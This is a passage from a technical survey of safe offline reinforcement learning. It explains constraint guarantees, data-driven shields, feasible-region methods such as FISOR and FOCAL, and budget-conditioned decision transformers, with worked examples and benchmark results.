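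If the data cover no feasible policy, C* is infinite and the theorems provide no guarantee. For example, a log that contains only fast trips gives no evidence about the slow route's cost, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find a feasible policy from it. PDOCRL would still return a policy without a warning.

Without a safety budget, Ko and colleagues can guarantee a return close to that of any policy that the data cover. With a budget, their guarantee requires the data to cover the best feasible policy, not just a good one, because an unsafe policy may earn so much more than a suboptimal safe one that it still scores higher under the maximum penalty on cost.

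Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before trying to improve a policy, and to hold off deployment when it is poor.

### Guarantees relative to current practice

Comparing the new policy with the one already in use requires less of the data, because the records come from that policy. *Safe policy improvement* asks for a policy π that satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where π_b is the current policy, or *baseline*, and ζ is a permitted loss. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on a well-known method of this kind, SPIBB. It keeps the baseline's probability for any action that the data contain only a few times in a given state, and moves the remaining probability to the best-looking of the other actions.

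Suppose a baseline policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log contains the third only twice. SPIBB leaves the third at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value. This keeps it from shifting probability to a rarely tried action that looks good by luck.

"Safe" here means that the return is unlikely to fall much below the baseline's. If the baseline takes a dangerous action that is rare in the log, SPIBB keeps taking it just as often. One could also require that the cost be unlikely to rise much, but a policy with about the same cost as the baseline is no use if the baseline is over budget.

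A *high-confidence test* checks directly whether a policy stays within the budget. The designer trains a candidate policy on part of the data and reserves the rest to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. The candidate passes only if this limit is within the budget. Thomas and colleagues proposed algorithms in 2019 that end with such a test and return no solution if the candidate fails. The reserved data must play no part in training, because training favours policies whose costs happen to look too low in the data it uses. Testing one candidate after another on the same reserved data weakens the guarantee for the same reason.

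For n independent trips, each costing between 0 and M, a standard upper bound on a policy's expected cost, with confidence 1 − δ, is the average cost plus M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If trips cost at most 100, the average is 20 and the budget is 25, showing with 95% confidence that the candidate policy meets the budget requires about 600 trips by that policy. Offline, the trips come from π_β, so the test has to weight each trip's cost by the product of π(a | s)/π_β(a | s) over its steps. If this ratio can reach 2 at each of ten steps, a weight can reach 1,024, and the same bound requires more than 600 million trips. Tighter bounds require fewer, but long episodes remain difficult, and no weighting can test an action that π_β never takes.

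### Shields built from data

A *shield* is a filter that removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses one. Designers usually calculate it from a known model of the system, but Galesloot and colleagues calculate one from a dataset. They assume the designer knows which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

The program first estimates the probability of every possible transition and puts a margin of

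√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s, a)) )

on either side, where N(s, a) is the number of records of that action in that state. To get δ_T, it divides the permitted chance of error by the number of transitions, so that all the intervals hold at once with the chosen confidence. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.22 after 100 records and 0.07 after 1,000.

Next, it finds the worst case within these intervals. It gives target states a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. An action's value is the lowest average value of the next state that the intervals allow, and a state's value is that of its best action. Repeating this calculation until the values settle gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield permits an action if its bound is above 1 − θ.

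Suppose an action seems to end in a hole 10% of the time and at the goal otherwise. With a threshold of θ = 0.2, the shield blocks the action after 100 records because the worst-case probability of ending in a hole is 32%. After 1,000 records, the worst case is 17%, so the shield permits it. The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every permitted action also meets the threshold in the real system.

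This is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the action being checked. Galesloot and colleagues note that the shield ignores past risk. In a corridor, for example, each step might offer either a risk-free exit to the target or a rewarding move with a 10% risk of a fall. With θ = 0.2 and enough data, the shield permits the risky move every time. A policy that makes this move ten times in a row has a 65% chance of falling.

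The program combines the shield with SPIBB by removing the blocked actions from the baseline and dividing their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline. Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs per experiment, and averaged the results over all runs and over the worst ten. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large datasets the two versions usually did about equally well. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

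The researchers judged safety from the reward, which was negative only in unsafe states. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters such states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too. Part of the shielded version's advantage comes from information that ordinary SPIBB lacks, such as which states are unsafe.

The theorem probably explains little of the success with small datasets. It requires every state to have a permitted action, and there may be none when the intervals are wide. The program then falls back on the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the ghost maze, which has about 118,000 states and a threshold of 1%, an action that might lead to a ghost would need roughly 80,000 records in that one state before its margin fell to 1%.

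## Feasible regions: zero violations from every state where that is possible

A policy that provably meets a limit on average cost can still commit some violations. For some harms, such as a burst boiler, a designer may want no violations at all. This is impossible from some states, such as when a car is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. Methods based on *feasible regions* therefore aim for zero violations from every state where some policy can achieve that, and for the least harm from all other states.

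### The worst future violation

A *violation function*, h(s), is positive if state s breaks the safety rule and zero or negative if it does not. For a car approaching a wall, h can be the negative of the distance to the wall, so h = −4 when the car is 4 m away. A value of 2 means the car needed 2 m more room than it had.

The value of a policy is now the largest h on the path that it follows from s, and the best value that any policy can achieve is

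V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t).

The *largest feasible region* is the set {s : V_h(s) ≤ 0}. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity as V_h(s), except that the first action is a and the best policy is followed afterwards. Because V_h is a maximum instead of a sum, a good trip cannot offset a bad one, and there is no budget to choose.

Suppose the car is 4 m from the wall. At each step it travels as many metres as its speed, and full braking then reduces the speed by 1. From speed 2, the car stops after 2 + 1 = 3 m, so V_h = −1. From speed 3, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 m, so V_h = 2. Both states are safe now, with h = −4, but only the one at speed 2 is feasible.

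Logs often don't show which safe states are infeasible. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot just before a collision. The log ends in a safe state, without the crash that would have followed.

These definitions come from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory for computing which states a system can reach or avoid. Its classical solvers use a known model and a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables require 100 million points and ten require 10²⁰. The definition of V_h above also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. For random systems, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the region as the states from which the probability of ever violating the rule can be reduced to zero.

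### Too little braking, or too much

An offline program can learn only from the braking in its log. Suppose every recorded driver braked gently, reducing speed by 0.5 per step. From speed 2, the car then needs 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 m to stop, so the program wrongly classifies the state as infeasible. Its policy will approach walls more slowly than necessary, which lowers its reward but causes no crash.

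The opposite error, classifying an infeasible state as feasible, is dangerous. Suppose the network estimates that an action no driver took would reduce speed by 2 per step. From speed 3, the car would stop after 3 + 1 = 4 m, exactly at the wall. The program therefore classifies the state as feasible and lets the car enter it, after which no real action can prevent the crash. As with cost critics, minimising over actions makes this error more likely.

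### Why a cost value of zero is a poor test

With exact values, an ordinary cost critic could define the same region as the states from which some policy has an expected future cost of zero. But costs are never negative, so the true value of every feasible state is the minimum, zero, and any overestimate excludes the state.

Suppose the critic's errors can be as large as 0.3. For the car at speed 2, the estimate of V_h lies between −1.3 and −0.7, so the car still passes. Its true cost value is 0, but the same error could raise the estimate to 0.3, which fails the test. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would admit dangerous states, because with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 that is 150 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.22.

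*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tests on eight simulated tasks. When V_h was replaced with a cost value in the paper's method, the reward fell on every task, from an average of 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost went over the limit on two.

### How FISOR learns the region

The method of Zheng and colleagues is called FISOR. For each record, it moves Q_h(s, a) towards the target

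(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) },

which they call the *feasible Bellman operator*. The maximum carries the worst later violation back to earlier states. The term (1 − γ)h(s) ensures that the recursion has only one solution. With γ = 1, a critic that returned 100 everywhere would satisfy it, since the maximum of h(s) and 100 is 100. The price is a small distortion: with γ = 0.99, the car at speed 3 gets a value of 1.90 instead of 2.

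V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h of any action in s′, but searching all actions would include unrecorded ones, such as the imaginary brakes. FISOR instead fits V_h to the Q_h values of recorded actions by *reversed expectile regression*, which uses the kind of asymmetric error described earlier for a cost critic. Overestimates count τ/(1 − τ) times as much as underestimates, which is nine times as much at the τ = 0.9 used in the experiments. As τ approaches 1, V_h approaches the lowest value among the recorded actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this property to learn V_h from recordings of extreme driving.

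At τ = 0.9, V_h still depends on how often the log contains the safe action. For the car at speed 2, full braking has Q_h = −1. Coasting for one step before braking takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 m, so it has Q_h = 1. If the records are evenly divided between the two actions, V_h is −0.8. If only 5% of them show braking, V_h is about 0.36, and the program classifies the state as infeasible even though the log contains the safe action.

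The scale of h changes this balance. The benchmark datasets record only costs, not distances, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 when the cost is zero and to 25 otherwise. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero. With these labels, if each recorded action in a state either leads straight to a violation or avoids one for good, about 73% of the actions have to be safe before V_h falls to zero. This threshold makes FISOR cautious and probably explains some of its modest rewards.

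But FISOR can also miss rare accidents, because Q_h is fitted to the average of its targets. An action that causes a violation 3% of the time has an average target of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 25 = −0.22, so FISOR classifies it as feasible. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with random disturbances.

### Different aims inside and outside the region

Inside the estimated region, FISOR looks for the most rewarding action among those with Q_h ≤ 0. Outside it, a violation is unavoidable, so the method ignores reward and tries to make the worst violation as small as possible. In both cases the policy has to stay near the behaviour policy π_β. The solution is a weighted form of behavioural cloning, with these weights:

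- inside the region, exp(α₁A(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise,
- outside the region, exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)), where A_h = Q_h − V_h.

Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 3 and α₂ to 5. For the car at speed 2, coasting gets a weight of zero however much reward it earns. At speed 3, braking has Q_h = 2, while coasting for a step has Q_h = 5 because the car then needs 9 m to stop. If V_h is 2, braking gets a weight of 1 and coasting gets e⁻¹⁵, so the policy almost always brakes.

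This approach needs no Lagrange multiplier. The critics' training also doesn't depend on the policy, so a bad policy cannot make them less accurate. The drawback of this separation is that the reward critic ignores the safety filter. Suppose a left turn leads to a choice between a forbidden shortcut worth 10 and a safe road worth 2, while a right turn leads to a safe road worth 6. The reward critic values the left turn at 10, and the turn itself is feasible, so the policy goes left. The filter then blocks the shortcut, and the policy earns 2 instead of 6.

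FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, so it can represent both swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle. In training, FISOR multiplies the model's error on each recorded action by the weight above. To choose an action, it generates 16 candidates with the model and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

### FISOR's benchmark results

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 evaluation episodes per run. The table gives the averages.

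| Task group | Tasks | Cost limit per episode | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 9 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay within the benchmark's budget for average cost, meaning a normalised cost below 1, on every task. It trains for zero violations, but its cost was 0.00 on only seven tasks. On one task where a car pushes a box, its normalised cost was 0.89, or about nine units of cost per episode.

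The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method and tested it on six car tasks. Without the objective for infeasible states, the cost exceeded the limit on five of them, by a factor of up to 6.5. A robot that started in the true feasible region and never left it would not need that objective, so the robots must often have been in states that the critic judged infeasible. Replacing the diffusion model with a single bell curve also pushed the cost over the limit on five of the six tasks.

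Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to limited data coverage, because FISOR can restrict actions only in recorded states and the policy may visit others. Even so, FISOR stayed within the limits when they trained it on a tenth of the data, while the competing methods they retrained failed.

### Shrinking sets instead of discounted values

Discounting also limits how far ahead FISOR can detect danger. With labels of −1 and 25 and γ = 0.99, a state n steps before an unavoidable violation has

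V_h = 26 × 0.99ⁿ − 1.

This is negative when the violation is more than 324 steps away, so the program classifies the state as feasible. If violations were labeled 1 instead of 25, this would happen when the violation is more than 68 steps away.

Wang and Zhang avoid discounting by computing a sequence of sets. The first, K₀, contains every state that is safe now. Each later set K_{k+1} keeps the states in K_k from which some action leads back into K_k, so K_k contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for k more steps. The car at speed 3 is in K₀ and K₁, because it is still 1 m from the wall after one step, but it is not in K₂. At speed 2 it is in every set. Under mild conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the feasible region. Membership is a yes-or-no label, so a distant violation counts as much as a near one.

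Offline, a classifier estimates the probability that the recorded behaviour leads from a state into the previous set without a violation. The state stays in the set if the estimate reaches a threshold. A wrong exclusion is permanent and can lead to more exclusions, because the states leading to the excluded one lose a safe continuation. To limit this, Wang and Zhang never exclude a state if the log contains k safe steps from it.

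Their theorem applies to deterministic systems. It guarantees that the method recovers any part of the region where the behaviour policy has at least some minimum probability, at each step, of staying in that part. If that probability is 10% and the classifier is wrong by at most 3 percentage points, any threshold above 3% and up to 7% works. If the probability is 5%, with the same classifier error, no threshold is guaranteed to work. The theorem therefore does not cover safe manoeuvres that the recorded operators almost never made. In tests on 17 tasks, the method met the average cost limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

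### FAWAC: a budget in every state

*FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses "feasible" in a weaker sense, calling a state feasible if some policy's expected future cost from that state is at most κ. This definition permits violations, but a low cost from one starting state cannot offset a high cost from another, as it did in the example of the delivery robot's two depots.

FAWAC also clones recorded actions, with the weight

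exp( [A(s, a) − λ(s) A_C(s, a)] / η ),

where A_C is the cost advantage and η, set to 2, controls how sharply the weights differ. One variant learns a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. A simpler variant sets λ(s) to 20 where the estimated cost is over budget and to zero elsewhere. If an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, its weight is 1.65 in a state within budget and 0.01 in a state over budget.

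On six tasks, the simpler variant had an average reward of 0.59 and a normalised cost of 0.17, against 0.41 and 0.04 for FISOR. Its reward should be higher, since it is allowed some cost. The costs are averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40, which can hide a violation of the strictest limit. On one task the average was 0.78. If the same policy was used for all three limits, as the single training threshold of 7.32 suggests, its cost was about 13 per episode, above the strictest limit.

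The derivation assumes that every recorded state is feasible, which is unrealistic when most of the data are unsafe. For such data, Koirala and colleagues assume the opposite and drop reward from the weights, leaving exp(−A_C/η). They removed 90% of the runs with a cost of up to 30 from the datasets and tested this variant on the remaining data. The variant stayed within a cost limit of 20 on all six tasks, while FISOR exceeded it on one.

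### Barrier functions as filters

Control engineers often enforce safety with a *control barrier function*, B(s), which uses the opposite sign: B ≥ 0 means safe. For the car, B could be the distance left after full braking, which is −V_h. The controller has to satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −k·B,

for some positive constant k. With k = 0.5, B may fall by 2 per second when it is 4, but only by 0.5 per second when it is 1. It can approach zero but never cross it.

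A filter enforces this condition on a policy that may not account for safety. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem called a *quadratic programme* to find the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the condition. Suppose B = 1, k = 0.5 and B changes at a rate of −1 − u, where u is the car's acceleration. The condition then requires u ≤ −0.5. If the policy outputs 0.3, the filter changes it to −0.5, so the car brakes. An output of −0.8 already satisfies the condition and is left unchanged.

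The hard part is finding a valid B. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns one from records with a recursion like FISOR's, but with the signs reversed. It fits B directly to the outcomes recorded from each state, giving more weight to the good ones, rather than training a separate function for the value of each action. This is reasonable if every action has one certain outcome. Otherwise, the method may overestimate a state's safety because of lucky outcomes. For example, if a single action leads to B = 1 or B = −1 with equal probability, an expectile level of 0.9 gives the state a value of 0.8, so the state counts as safe even though the action leads to a crash half the time.

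The filter also has to predict how each action changes B, so Tayal and colleagues train a model of the system's dynamics for use at deployment. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle:

| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 48.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Cloning with V-OCBF filter | 98.3% |
| The same filter with the true dynamics | 99.5% |
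| Filter whose barrier was trained through the learned dynamics | 94.6% |

Using the learned model during training did more harm than using it in the filter, probably because training then relied on the model's predictions for actions outside the data. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. Errors in either network can break the guarantee. About one episode in 60 still ended in a collision.

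### FOCAL and a test with less unsafe data

*FOCAL*, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's critics and labels but changes how the policy learns from them. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors, so with α₁ = 3, overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the record's weight by 4.5. FOCAL instead trains a conditional variational autoencoder to reproduce each recorded action with a small shift. The shift is towards higher estimated reward inside the feasible region and towards lower Q_h outside it. Training leaves out unsafe actions recorded in feasible states.

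In use, the program draws 16 random codes and decodes them into candidate actions. Near danger, when V_h is close to zero, it draws the codes from a narrower range, which keeps the actions more typical of the data. Among the candidates with Q_h ≤ 0, it takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If no candidate has Q_h ≤ 0, it takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

With the same cost limits of 10 and 5, FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks. Its average reward was 0.47 on Safety-Gymnasium and 0.54 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for FISOR on the same tasks. On the driving tasks, the two methods had about the same reward, but FOCAL's normalised cost was higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.25 for FISOR. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps on one task where FISOR took about 18.

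These averages can again hide an unsafe policy. On one car task, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs, so the cost in one run must have been nearly twice the limit.

The researchers also tested what happens when the data contain fewer violations by retraining FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, for three robots with a speed limit.

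| Robot | Average cost of retained trajectories | Reward, all data | Reward, lowest-cost 20% | Normalised cost, lowest-cost 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 18.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.8 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

All three robots stayed within the threshold, though two earned much less reward. The retained trajectories still had an average cost above the limit of 10. Fewer than 3% of the original trajectories had no violations, which was too few to train on alone. The experiment therefore shows that FOCAL can cope with fewer unsafe examples, but it does not test FOCAL without any.

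### Zero violations in an estimated region

Zero violations follow by induction. If a state is feasible and the policy takes an action with Q_h ≤ 0, the next state is feasible too, and the same argument applies at every later step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which applies this idea to a program that can collect new data, notes that the learned version does not by itself guarantee safety. The induction requires the exact Q_h, a starting state inside the feasible region and, for a critic like FISOR's, a system in which random events cannot cause violations.

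To check how often their critic was wrong, the FOCAL researchers looked at steps that were followed by a violation later in the same episode, and counted those where the critic had classified the chosen action as feasible. The share was 12.5% on a task with a car, 22.1% with an ant and 25.7% with a drone. Some of these actions may have been feasible, with the mistake coming later. But in some cases the critic also classified the later actions as feasible, or the policy had no such actions left to choose. The researchers conclude that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in every state.

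Small risks also add up, as in the corridor example for shields. A policy with a 0.1% chance of leaving the true region at each step has a 63% chance of leaving it within 1,000 steps. Once it has left, no later action can prevent a violation.

"Zero violation" means that the policy is trained to avoid every action that the critic predicts will end in a violation, based on manoeuvres in the log. A designer can add a margin, for example by requiring Q_h ≤ −0.5 instead of Q_h ≤ 0. If h is a distance in metres, this protects the car against errors of up to half a metre in the critic's estimate. If h is instead a label of −1 or 25, a margin of 0.5 has no physical meaning, and the designer would need trial runs to find out how much protection it gives.

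## Policies that take the budget as an input

Most of the methods described so far fix the budget κ before training begins. In a Lagrangian method, κ determines where the multiplier λ settles, and in CPQ it is part of the reward critic's target. A designer who later wants a budget of 15 instead of 25 has to train a new policy. Changing λ alone would not be enough. For the delivery robot, the best λ is 4/30 for every budget between 10 and 40, but the best share of fast trips rises from none to all over that range.

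One can train a single policy that receives the budget as an input, along with the state, instead of a separate policy for each budget. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* that training separate policies for closely spaced budgets takes too much computation, while spacing them widely leaves the budgets in between without a policy. On the advertising platform where they tested their method, budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000 and could change daily.

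### Labelling each run with its own totals

The *decision transformer*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts actions with the kind of network used in language models. For each step of a recorded run, the program computes the *reward-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. The network receives the recent rewards-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict the next recorded action. To use it, a designer enters a desired total reward as the first reward-to-go. The method is a form of imitation learning in which each recorded action is labelled with its outcome. It needs no critic, so it avoids the bootstrapping that spreads errors about unrecorded actions.

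The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues adds a *cost-to-go*, the sum of the remaining costs, to the network's input. A run with a total cost of 35 becomes an example of how to act when the requested cost is 35, so training does not depend on any one budget. The network takes up to ten recent steps as input.

Adding this input did not make the policy safe, so Liu and colleagues made two further changes. The first is a policy that outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action. Training minimises

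E[ −log π(a | o) − α H(π) ],

where o is the network's input, H is the *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and α sets the weight of this term. The paper gives an example with two recorded actions that are safe and a third, unrecorded one that costs 10 but looks safe and most rewarding. A deterministic policy always takes the third action, while one that takes it half the time has an expected cost of 5. This halves the damage, but randomness would do harm in the opposite case, where the preferred action is safe and the others are not.

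The second change, *return relabelling*, deals with requests that no recorded run achieves. In the earlier example, four runs had costs of 10, 20, 35 and 40 and rewards of 6, 7, 5 and 10. If the designer requests a reward of 9 at a cost of 25, the network might miss either target. To teach it to give up reward rather than exceed the budget, the program finds the most rewarding run within the budget, which has a cost of 20 and a reward of 7. It adds a copy of this run to the data, with 2 added to every reward-to-go and 5 to every cost-to-go. The copy then pairs the requested reward and cost with the safe run's actions.

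Relabelling in effect applies the budget to each run instead of to the average across runs. For a budget of 25, the delivery robot's relabelled examples would all show the slow route, even though a half-and-half mixture of routes would be better.

### One episode with a budget of 10

During an episode, the program subtracts each reward and cost from the corresponding target as it occurs. In this made-up episode, the designer sets a reward target of 80, and each violation has a cost of 1.

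| Step | Reward-to-go | Cost-to-go | Before the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | Reward of 20, no violations |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | Reward of 25, 4 violations |
| 100 | 35 | 6 | Reward of 20, 6 violations |
| 150 | 15 | 0 | Reward of 10, 1 violation |
| 180 | 5 | −1 | |

At step 100, the network imitates runs that had six more violations from a similar state onward. At step 150, it imitates runs that had none. The policy can therefore become more careful after an unlucky start, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot do. But at step 180, just after the robot has gone over budget, the cost-to-go is negative and the network has to extrapolate. No training example has a negative cost-to-go, because costs are never negative and relabelling only raises the labels.

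The procedure also requires someone to measure costs as they occur. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it would rule out many medical uses, where harm may appear only weeks later.

### What the first experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five simulated tasks in which cars, drones and a four-legged robot ran along a corridor or around a circle. The data came from a PID Lagrangian method trained with a gradually rising cost limit, so they covered a wide range of costs. The table shows results for a budget of 10, averaged over the five tasks, with three training runs per task. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded return and 100 is the highest.

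| Version | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 |
| With a deterministic policy | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 |
| Decision transformer with cost-to-go only | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 |

Relabelling clearly matters, since removing it put every task over budget. The entropy term made little difference. The deterministic policy's average cost is high mostly because of one task, where its cost was 17.5 times the budget. Four value-based methods, including CPQ and COptiDICE, each went over budget on at least two tasks. About half of CDT's advantage over imitating safe runs came from a single drone task.

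One test of new budgets held the requested reward fixed and varied the requested cost. CDT's actual cost rose with the request and stayed below it. The budgets were new only in that nobody had trained a policy for them, since the data already contained runs with a wide range of total costs. Another test fixed the requested cost and raised the requested reward. CDT stayed within budget, while the version without relabelling eventually exceeded it.

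### Matching a total, luck and stitching

CDT learns to reproduce a total cost, whereas a budget is an upper limit. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such a network learns with unlimited data and perfect training. If F is the requested pair of totals, the policy is

π(a | s, F) = π_β(a | s) · P(F | s, a) / P(F | s).

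A policy conditioned on an outcome F favours the behaviour policy's actions that more often led to exactly F. Aiming for a cost of exactly 25 leaves no margin, so small errors can push the policy over the budget. In a related test, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate only runs with costs near the limit. It exceeded the budget on two of the five tasks, by a factor of 3.6 on one of them. Relabelling helps because the relabelled runs end with some of the budget unspent. CDT also did not simply match the requested total, since its average cost was 0.72.

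Relabelling does not solve the problem of luck. In the earlier example, the robot's fast route costs 400 on one trip in ten and nothing otherwise. Suppose half the recorded trips were fast and the designer requests a reward of 10 at no cost. The request matches 90% of fast trips and no slow ones, so it matches 45% of all trips. The formula gives the fast route a probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.45 = 1, so the robot takes it every time, at an average cost of 40. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

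Liu and colleagues studied a mild form of this problem by altering between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost runs in a drone dataset so that they appeared safe and rewarding. They tried two remedies, the first of which spreads the relabelling over several runs near the best one, while the second deletes runs with unusual totals. When 2% of the high-cost runs were altered, the normalised cost was 0.86 with the first remedy and 1.32 with the second. They did not test CDT on these data without a remedy, so the benefit of either is unknown. Neither remedy would help the delivery robot, because its lucky trips make up 90% of the fast ones and do not look unusual.

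Imitation also has trouble stitching together parts of different runs. Suppose each trip has two legs that meet at a market. In one recorded trip, the first leg has a reward of 2 and a cost of 20, and the second has a reward of 5 and no cost. In another, the first leg has a reward of 5 and no cost, and the second has a reward of 2 and a cost of 20. Joining the two legs with no cost would earn a reward of 10, but both recorded trips are labelled "reward 7, cost 20" at the start. The network therefore has no example of how to begin a trip when asked for a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. A critic could find the combination, because it estimates the market's value from what can happen after that point.

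Bai and colleagues prove that the gap between the requested and actual totals is at most a constant times

ε (1/α_F + 2) H².

Here H is the number of steps, α_F is the share of recorded behaviour that achieves exactly the requested totals, and ε is the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome. With 200 steps, a request that 1% of runs achieve and a departure once in 1,000 steps, the expression is 4,080. But if the reward per step is at most 1, returns can differ from the request by at most 200. The bound is useful only if the system is almost deterministic. The inequality for cost limits only how far the cost can fall below the request, while safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above it. The same argument would probably give that limit.

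### Adding critics to the sequence model

Bai and colleagues respond with a method called RCDT, which changes CDT's training in three ways. It gives each run a weight of

exp(αR) · sigmoid(γ_w(c_lim − C)),

where R and C are the run's total reward and cost, c_lim is a reference cost, and α and γ_w control how sharply the weights vary. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With c_lim = 20 and γ_w = 0.2, it is 0.98 for a run with no cost, 0.5 at a cost of 20 and 0.02 at a cost of 40. RCDT also adds a reward critic, to favour actions with high long-term value, and a cost critic with an adjustable multiplier.

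The critics can help with stitching, and a cost critic averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. But they reintroduce bootstrapping and its errors. The multiplier responds to a fixed reference cost chosen for each dataset, so the strength of the penalty does not depend on the budget the designer later requests.

Bai and colleagues tested one RCDT policy per dataset at three budgets, on 34 tasks with five training runs each. The average normalised cost was above 1 on 5 tasks for RCDT and on 11 tasks for CDT. The largest gain in reward was on the driving tasks, from 0.40 to 0.69. In an ablation on three tasks with a speed limit, removing the cost penalty raised the cost on all three, from 0.46 to 0.82 in one case, without increasing the reward.

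Like FAWAC's scores, these are averages over three budgets, so a policy could pass even if it did not adjust to the budget. A policy with a constant cost of 17 would score 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40, which average 0.99. RCDT's average was between 0.95 and 0.99 on nine tasks, so it probably exceeded at least one budget on some of them.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents QPT, which also uses critics when choosing actions. QPT generates 50 candidate actions by varying the requested reward while keeping the cost-to-go fixed. It treats the remaining budget as a limit rather than a target to match, discarding candidates whose estimated future cost exceeds it. It then takes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward.

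The test depends on the accuracy of the cost critic, and two features of the critic make its estimates too low. Its training target uses the lower of two cost estimates. For rewards, this is a standard precaution against overestimation, but for costs it makes underestimation more likely. The critic also discounts later costs, while the remaining budget counts them in full. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 per step for 200 steps has a discounted total of 8.7, which is within a limit of 10, but the actual total is 20.

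QPT's average cost stayed within a budget of 10 on all 38 benchmark tasks, while CDT's exceeded it on 15. On a hopping robot, choosing among candidates raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.88 and slightly lowered the cost. On three button-pressing tasks, however, QPT earned less than the lowest recorded return. The researchers used evaluation results to choose which configuration of each method to report, giving priority to safety. A designer without trial runs could not make that choice, so the perfect safety record overstates what QPT would achieve in practice.

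The paper's theorem does not explain these results, because it assumes that the critics make the best actions more likely at every step and derives the improvement from that assumption. QPT's scores are not directly comparable with RCDT's, because Bai and colleagues used looser budgets on many tasks and left out the four button-pressing tasks, where CDT exceeded the budget by factors of 5 to 7 in the QPT experiments.

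### Planners and value functions that accept a budget

TREBI, a method by Lin and colleagues, plans with a diffusion model trained on the recorded runs. The model generates possible futures, and the program steers them towards higher reward, and also towards lower cost if a plan's estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget z. The robot takes the first action, incurs a cost c, and plans again at regular intervals with a remaining budget of (z − c)/γ. The program divides by the discount factor γ because the budget limits the discounted total cost. For example, with γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 reduces a budget of 10 to 9.09.

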